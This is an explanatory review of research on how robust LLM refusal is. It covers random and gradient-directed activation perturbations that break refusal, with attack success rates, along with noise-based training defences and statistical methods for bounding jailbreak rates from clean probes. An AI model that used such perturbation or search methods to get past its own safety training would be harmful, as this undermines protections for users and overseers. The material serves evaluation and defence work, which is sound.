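A fair test of whether direction matters compares a random push with a directed push of the same length. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on activations in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They added a vector to the activation at one layer before the model chose each token of its answer. The random vector was Gaussian noise, and the directed vector came from the signs of the gradient for a harmful opening phrase, much like the single gradient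 step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images.

They then rescaled both vectors to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation, which also gives them the same length. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, so adding one of equal length turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. These shifts are large geometrically, though Gu and colleagues call them minor.

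The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests. Under "Any layer", a request counts as broken if the attack worked on at least one of the model's layers (28 or 32, depending on the model).

| Model | Best layer, random | Best layer, gradient | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
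| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

At the best single layer, the gradient direction was much more effective on both Instruct models, the ones with refusal training. The gap nearly disappeared when the attack could try every layer, partly because it then had many chances to succeed. Those chances were not independent, since requests that succeeded at one layer tended to succeed at others.

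Testing each request at many layers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of answers. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, it would count 81% of requests as broken across 32 layers even if the model never complied. The figures for the best layer are therefore more trustworthy.

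Those figures depend on the random seed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random noise at the best layer gave rates of 42%, 56% and 65% with three seeds. The main comparison used the seed with the lowest rate. With the other two, the gradient's advantage would shrink from about 40 points to 26 or 17.

The effect of a gradient perturbation also depends on the phrase used to compute it. When Gu and colleagues used a typical refusal instead of a harmful phrase, the ASR at the best layer fell to 28% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, well below the ASR for random noise, and to 49% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This makes sense if the perturbation makes the chosen phrase more likely. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would make the phrase less likely, but this is probably a notation error.

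Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so random noise of the same length as the activation typically moves it only 1/64 of that length in any given direction. If the refusal boundary were flat and a single random push crossed it 41% of the time, the boundary would be only about 0.4% of the activation's length away. A push of the same length aimed straight at the boundary would then go almost 300 times as far as needed. Comparing random and gradient pushes at this length therefore gives little information about how much closer the boundary is in the gradient direction. Measuring that would require shortening both pushes until they fail.

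Gu and colleagues sent 20 requests to a smaller base model and plotted the loss for shifts from zero up to full length. The loss changed much more sharply along the gradient than along a random direction.

### From 17% to 72% in two steps

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compare random and optimised directions of equal length. They added 64 random directions, all perpendicular to each other, one at a time to the activations at an early layer, and 17% of the answers were harmful. They then optimised the directions without changing their length. After one step, 30% of the answers were harmful, and after two steps, 72% were. The rate stayed between 62% and 72% with further steps.

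The optimisation rewarded directions that caused large changes in the activations ten layers later, similarly across requests, while keeping the 64 effects distinct. It did not target any harmful phrase. It seems that, on harmful requests, the directions the later layers are most sensitive to often lead out of refusal.

Random directions weaken refusal less when researchers add the same one throughout an answer, a technique known as steering. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, though the conference version gives 1% to 13%. Directions that stand for harmless concepts raised compliance by similar amounts.

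Some harmless directions may affect refusal because they overlap with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors meant to change other behaviours. Jailbreak success rates rose by up to 57% with some vectors and fell by up to 50% with others. The researchers attribute this to how much each vector overlaps with the directions that control refusal. A random vector in thousands of dimensions would overlap with those directions only slightly.

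### Shorter noise and the pull of the later layers

Much smaller noise can also weaken refusal in at least some models. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to activations, scaled to the activations' standard deviation. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a higher number means more damage.

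| Noise relative to activations | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No typical refusal phrase | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 8% | 13% | 8.3 |
| 5% | 14% | 12% | 17% | 9.6 |
| 8% | 20% | 19% | 24% | 12.3 |
| 10% | 26% | 37% | 32% | 15.9 |
| 12% | 23% | 63% | 56% | 22.3 |

The three middle columns are attack success rates under different judges. The rates are roughly the same up to 8% noise. At 12%, Llama Guard flags 63% of the answers, while the HarmBench classifier flags fewer than it did at 10%, probably because many answers are no longer refusals but don't contain usable harmful content either. Success under the HarmBench classifier therefore peaks and then falls, as it did with noise on embeddings.

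Noise hardly changed Qwen2-7B-Instruct's ASR under the HarmBench classifier, which was 29.7% without noise, 30.4% with 10% noise and 33.9% with 15%. Its perplexity also rose more slowly than Llama 3's, so Qwen2 seems less sensitive to this noise in general.

Models tolerate short noise, possibly because their later layers correct it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gradually rotated activations from ordinary text in random directions, without changing their length, and measured how quickly the output of the following layers moved. The output moved slowly near the original activation, so the layers compressed small differences. It moved fastest after a rotation of about 90 degrees.

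They call the slow areas basins because activations inside one tend to move closer together. Two activations from real text usually have a barrier between them, where the layers push neighbouring points apart. Artificial activations with similar statistics lack this barrier and tend to share a basin.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusal and another for compliance along the refusal direction. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. Brief noise may therefore fade before it affects the answer, while longer noise may carry the activation over the barrier between the basins. The crossing formula accounts for neither effect, because it treats all movement towards the boundary as permanent.

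As noise increases, refusal seems to fail before coherence does. Gu and colleagues used noise that rotated activations by about 45 degrees, and the model could still write readable answers to harmful requests. Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether random noise moves activations from the refusal basin to the compliance basin, so the link between the two findings is a conjecture.

### Training a model to withstand noise

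If noise can break refusal, developers can add noise during training to teach the model to refuse anyway. Gu and colleagues identified the layers where random noise did the most harm. They then added noise to those layers and trained each model for 20 steps to give its original, safe answer. They averaged the new weights with the old ones so that accuracy on a common-sense test fell by no more than five percentage points.

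This helped some models far more than others. The ASR, averaged over the most fragile layer and its neighbours, fell from 57% to 22% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The new weights made up only 10% of the final average for that model, compared with 50% for the other two, so the improvement may have been small because little of the training was kept.

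These tests used random noise, as the training did, so they don't show whether the models also resist perturbations along a gradient direction. Image networks trained with random noise mostly did not, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their digit classifier.

Liu and colleagues add noise to the weights instead. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they run ten steps of a refinement that needs no gradients:

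1. It draws a random change to the weights.
2. It measures the loss with that change added, and again with it subtracted.
3. It moves the weights along the change, towards the side with the lower loss.

This lowers the average loss across weights close to the current ones, which favours weights where a disturbance does little harm. The measured benefit was small. With 10% activation noise on Llama 3, ordinary safety training cut the ASR under the HarmBench classifier from 25.7% to 21.1%, and the refinement cut it to 19.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The refinement did better against quantization, which stores weights and activations with fewer digits. With four-bit weights and activations, it lowered the ASR from 14.7% to 12.3%.

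Chen and colleagues instead trained models against directions chosen by an optimiser. In each round, they searched for 64 varied directions that stop the model from refusing, then trained it to refuse under all of them while still answering harmless questions. They compared this with an earlier method that searches for a single push towards a fixed harmful answer. The table shows each model's average score across seven kinds of jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer, and the share of harmless but delicate questions it refused.

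| Model | Harm score: original | One targeted attack | Varied attacks | Harmless questions refused: original | One targeted attack | Varied attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10% | 38% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1% | 5% | 4% |

The jailbreaks in this test were ordinary prompts, so training against pushes on activations also protected against typed attacks. Training on the varied attacks gave better protection on average on all three models and caused fewer needless refusals. On Llama 3, about two thirds of the advantage came from one attack that disguises requests as code. The optimiser had found directions that made models answer in code, which would explain why this training helped.

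Chen and colleagues attribute the protection to the variety of the directions. The 64 most dissimilar of their 512 directions protected Qwen2.5 as well as all 512 did, so many of the 512 were redundant. Separating the effect of variety from that of number would also require testing 64 similar directions. The comparison with the earlier method doesn't isolate variety either, because it changes both the goal of the search and the number of directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed vector explores only straight lines out from an activation, while real jailbreaks may follow more complicated paths.

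Noise can serve as a defence even without training. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to copies of the embeddings and combines the results for each token of the answer. As with SmoothLLM's vote, this should help only if most noisy copies of an attack lead to refusal. The noise vectors must be long enough to disrupt the attack but short enough to leave refusal intact. At the length that Dubey and colleagues used on Llama 3.1, more than half of the noisy copies of a plain harmful request produced harmful answers, so combining them would tend to favour compliance.

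### If refusal has a wall on every side

A boundary that curves around the refused prompt could reconcile these results. Suppose the refusal region is a ball in 81,920 dimensions with a radius of 100r, and the prompt is inside it at distance r from the nearest point of its surface. A push of length r in the right direction is enough to leave the ball. Random noise runs almost at right angles to that direction, so by the Pythagorean theorem it leaves the ball once its length exceeds

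√(100² − 99²) × r ≈ 14r.

The change is abrupt because there are so many dimensions. Noise of length 13r escapes less than once in 2,000 tries, while noise of length 15r escapes more than 99% of the time. Even noise of length 286r would cross a flat boundary at the same distance only 16% of the time.

In this picture, direction determines whether a short push breaks refusal but hardly matters for a long one. That would explain success rates above 50%, because long noise leaves the refusal region whichever way it points. The picture also fits the closed refusal region that Gao and colleagues described in Vicuna-7B. The layers' tendency to correct short disturbances could keep refusal stable in every direction up to a certain length.

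A ball is still too simple a model of the refusal region, because it doesn't explain why an attack on Phi-4-mini needed noise only 39% as long as the prompt while one on GLM-4 needed 220%. It also predicts a sudden jump in the success rate as noise increases, but in tests by Liu and colleagues the rate on Llama 3 rose gradually. Requests at different distances from the surface would smooth out the jump, as would random sampling of answers. Leaving the refusal region also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the model produces nonsense in part of the space outside it.

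Averages over 100 requests can't show whether the refusal region has a flat boundary or is closed. A clearer test would be to take one refused request at a time, increase the length of the noise vector in small steps, and record how many answers comply, refuse or make no sense at each step. If the boundary is flat, compliance should rise slowly and stay below 50%. If the region is closed, refusals should stop within a narrow range of lengths, whatever the direction of the noise.

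## What can an evaluator conclude when random probes find nothing?

Suppose the librarian sends the chatbot 10,000 randomly misspelt versions of the reader's question, and the chatbot refuses every one. Its true failure rate might be zero, or just too low to show up in 10,000 tries.

### The highest rate a clean test allows

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of

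(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

The librarian's 10,000 refusals are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that fails once in a million tries would pass the test 99% of the time. If readers then sent it 10 million such questions, it would name the murderer about 10 times on average, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never doing so. Only questions that contain the forbidden request count towards the 10 million. Feng and colleagues account for this in a version of their extrapolation from repeated rewording, which assumes that only some incoming prompts are harmful.

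If the judge misses some jailbreaks, the upper limit on the jailbreak rate is higher. FAR.AI's judges missed 24% of real jailbreaks in the hand-labelled sample described earlier. A judge with that miss rate raises the limit from 3 to about 4 in 10,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm before applying the 3/n rule.

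An evaluator's conclusion also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, all answers that aren't refusals, and those answers plus gibberish.

### Ten thousand tries may be fewer than they look

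The formula assumes independent tries. If the 10,000 probes are 25 rewordings of each of 400 questions, the results for one question will tend to agree. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this by dividing the number of tries by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tries per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 probes then carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 10 in 10,000. This is an approximation, and for a published limit Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

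Kaur gives an example from the documentation of Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the share of prompts that draw harmful answers between 0.3% and 3.1%. But it sampled five answers per prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate a user would experience.

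### Why the limit does not cover a search

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the probes. An attacker who searches for jailbreaks draws inputs differently and may make nearly every attempt in a region the probes almost never reached.

If the boundary is flat, even many failed probes rule out only a short distance. Suppose 10,000 draws of noise of length R all fail on the 20-token prompt with 81,920 numbers. The crossing rate is then at most about 3 in 10,000, so by the crossing formula the boundary is at least R/83 away. An attacker who knows the right direction might therefore need a push only 1/83 as long as the noise. A million failed draws would raise the minimum distance only to R/63, which is about a third farther for a hundred times as many draws.

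An evaluator can run searches instead of random probes, but each whole search counts as one trial in Kaur's terms, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If ten independent searches all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 26%.

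A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the method breaks most unsafe models and few safe ones. Suppose a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the method also breaks 85% of safe models, one failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate how often the method breaks unsafe models by running it on a model they know to be unsafe, though Kaur found that developers almost never report such a check.

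### Rare prompts and rare answers

An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can come from rare answers or from rare prompts. One chatbot might name the murderer in one answer out of 10,000, whatever the wording, while another might always name the murderer for one wording in 10,000 and never for the rest. Sending 10,000 wordings once each can't distinguish the two, but sampling many answers to each wording can.

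Even sampling many answers per prompt can miss harmful ones that follow unlikely openings. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) fixed the first token of the answer and sampled 100 continuations from it. On Gemma 4, 94 prompts produced no harmful continuations from the top-ranked first token. But for 64 of these, at least one of the 100 first tokens tested produced harmful continuations at least half the time. The same was true of 34 of 64 such prompts on Gemma 3 and 30 of 87 on Qwen 3.8. Some of those openings may be so improbable that users would hardly ever see them.

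### Importance sampling

Measuring a rate of one in a billion with random tries would take billions of them. Importance sampling can take far fewer. It draws more often from inputs that are likely to succeed, then gives each success a smaller weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. Let h(x) be 1 if x succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate from n draws is

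(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For example, suppose one in 1,000 of the librarian's random rewordings addresses the chatbot as a detective. Suppose also that only those rewordings ever work, and that 1% of them do. The success rate is then 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random tries would find nothing about 90% of the time.

If the librarian instead picks a detective wording half of the time, about 500 of 1,000 tries use one and about 5 succeed. Each detective wording is 500 times as likely as before, so each success counts as 1/500. The estimate is 5 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

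The method is less reliable if the librarian has overlooked some wordings that work. Suppose wordings outside the detective group also succeed at a rate of 1 in 100,000, making the true overall rate about 2 in 100,000. The 500 tries outside the group have only a 0.5% chance of including such a success, so nearly every run still gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. A run that does include one gives about 2 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is correct only because these rare overestimates offset the many underestimates.

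When a run has no successes, its estimate is exactly zero. The 3/n limit does not apply to that estimate, because the tries did not come from the original distribution.

### Estimating how rare a prompt is

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two kinds of importance sampling over prompts. The rare event they studied was a random prompt making one particular token the model's top choice for the next token, rather than a jailbreak. They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or Spanish words.

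They ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts to measure how often it output each token, then chose up to 256 target tokens per setting with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 samples, which is usually too few for random sampling to produce the target token even once.

The gradient-based method treats each position in the prompt separately:

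1. It draws a batch of prompts and computes how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, according to the gradient.
2. It averages these effects into a score s for each token at each position.
3. It multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where T is a constant that controls how strongly the scores count, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
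4. It draws the next batch from the new distribution, updates the scores and repeats.
5. It averages the weighted estimates from all batches.

This method can miss prompts that work only through a combination of tokens, such as two final tokens that must match. The Markov-chain method can handle combinations because it scores whole prompts. It takes a random walk that changes one token at each step, using the gradient to guide proposals much as GCG does. An acceptance rule makes the walk visit each prompt x in proportion to p(x) × e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit. The method discards the early part of the walk and weights the rest.

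Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no successful prompt. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) collects activations from ordinary prompts, splits each one into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pairing. It then calculates the share of the recombined activations that would produce the target token. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

The table converts their results into a typical error factor. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically five times too high or too low. The second column shows the error from making the same best guess for every token.

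| Model | Same guess for all | QLD | Gradient-based | Markov-chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The gradient-based method got worse as the models grew, probably because its linear approximation fits larger models less well. The table also makes all the methods look better than they would in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a curve fitted to known true rates, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't have. The adjustment also replaced zeros with small positive numbers.

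An evaluator can turn almost any jailbreak search into an estimator of this kind if they can calculate how likely the search's prompts are under both distributions. But the estimator then misses any jailbreaks that the search can't find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

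### Estimating how rare an answer is

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer to it. They sample from an unsafe version of the same model:

1. They weaken refusal by removing part of the refusal direction from the activations.
2. They keep the unsafe version close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
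3. They use a tenth of the requests to choose settings that should give the steadiest estimates.
4. They sample answers from the unsafe version and have a judge label them.
5. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Weakening refusal too much can make the estimate less reliable. The unsafe version then produces many harmful answers that the original would almost never write, so the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights.

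They first sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, without any jailbreak. The table compares the results with those from a single answer at temperature 0. All the models are from 2024 except Olmo 3, which is from 2025.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one try | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
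| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because independent false flags at a rate of one in 10,000 would alone make 63% of requests count as broken.

Estimates based on 1,000 samples from the unsafe version mostly agreed with those based on 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They made this comparison only for requests with at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the much lower rates that the method also estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

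A low rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request is weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. They checked the pattern on a subset of 100 requests by directly sampling 100 answers per prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. On Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

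They also used these estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts. If a share F of prompts has a harm rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of the rewordings, and the resulting forecasts were close for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of requests already represented in the 30%, while an attacker's prompts could differ far more.

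### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published a method in July 2026 that breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of continuing to the next. They score an activation by how far the target token's logit is above the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. For rising levels L₁, L₂, … up to zero,

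P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × …

The method works on activations instead of text:

1. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts.
2. It sets the next level so that about 40% of them reach it, and records that share.
3. It discards the rest and replaces them with copies of the survivors.
4. It moves the copies around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level, so that they spread out.
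5. It repeats from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiplies the recorded shares.

With a share of 40% at each stage, a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

Parulekar and Liu used the same tiny models and random prompts as Wu and Hilton, but scored the raw estimates. Both methods that search over prompts often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD never returned zero but tended to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The typical spread of its errors was a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the setting, compared with 4 to about 60 for QLD.

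Repeating a run would not reveal these errors. Five runs on the same token usually agreed to within about 25%, even when all of them were far off. The errors seem to come mainly from the assumed distribution of activations, which keeps the random moves realistic. In one of the paper's checks, which covered 12 target tokens on hexadecimal prompts, the share of estimates that were at least a thousand times too low rose from 8% with the standard assumption to 92% with a bell curve, which makes extreme activations rarer.

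The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the others on two of the three models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. Part of that lead comes from the rarest tokens, whose true rates are uncertain because, at one in a billion, even 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four successes. When underestimates counted for more, as they probably should in a safety test, QLD did better. It was also 300 to 400 times faster.

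Some activations may not correspond to any text, so an estimate from either activation method can include failures that no user could trigger. Parulekar and Liu also point out that nobody has tested their method on a modern model or on whole harmful answers.

### What a report on random probes should state

"We found no jailbreaks in 10,000 random probes" is hard to interpret without the following details:

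- The report should name the space in which the evaluator made the changes, since typos, embedding noise and activation noise reach different inputs.
- It should give the size of each change, such as the share of characters edited or the length of the noise relative to the input vector, together with the layer if the noise acts on activations.
- The number of tries should include the number of separate requests, rewordings per request and answers per rewording, with successes counted in the same units.
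- It should describe any feedback used, including a preliminary trial to choose the noise level, because feedback turns independent probes into a search.
- It should identify the judge, define a success and estimate how many real jailbreaks the judge misses.

A usable report might read: "We took 400 refused requests, made 25 copies of each by swapping 5% of the characters at random, and sampled one answer per copy at temperature 1. We used no feedback. A judge that misses about a quarter of harmful answers flagged none of the 10,000." A reader can then calculate an upper limit on the jailbreak rate, adjust it for missed jailbreaks and the similarity among copies of the same request, and see that it applies only to light typos.

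Current practice falls well short of this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and tries.

### What random probes are good for

Most people who mistype a question aren't trying to jailbreak the chatbot. Random typos are a fair model of what they send, so the 3/n limit is the relevant measure for them. Random probes are also easy to run because they need no gradients, scores or expert. They can reveal serious faults, such as the single added space that made Vicuna comply with every request.

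Clean results are strong evidence against common failures. If a model failed on 1% of tries, 299 independent probes would find at least one failure 95% of the time. Detecting a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 probes, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur also compares pairs of possible harm rates, where one rate is twice the other. After 520 clean prompts, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14, while the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

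Comparing two versions of a model takes more data. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The starting questions should also resemble real ones. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The librarian would measure everyday reliability better by adding typos to questions that readers have asked.
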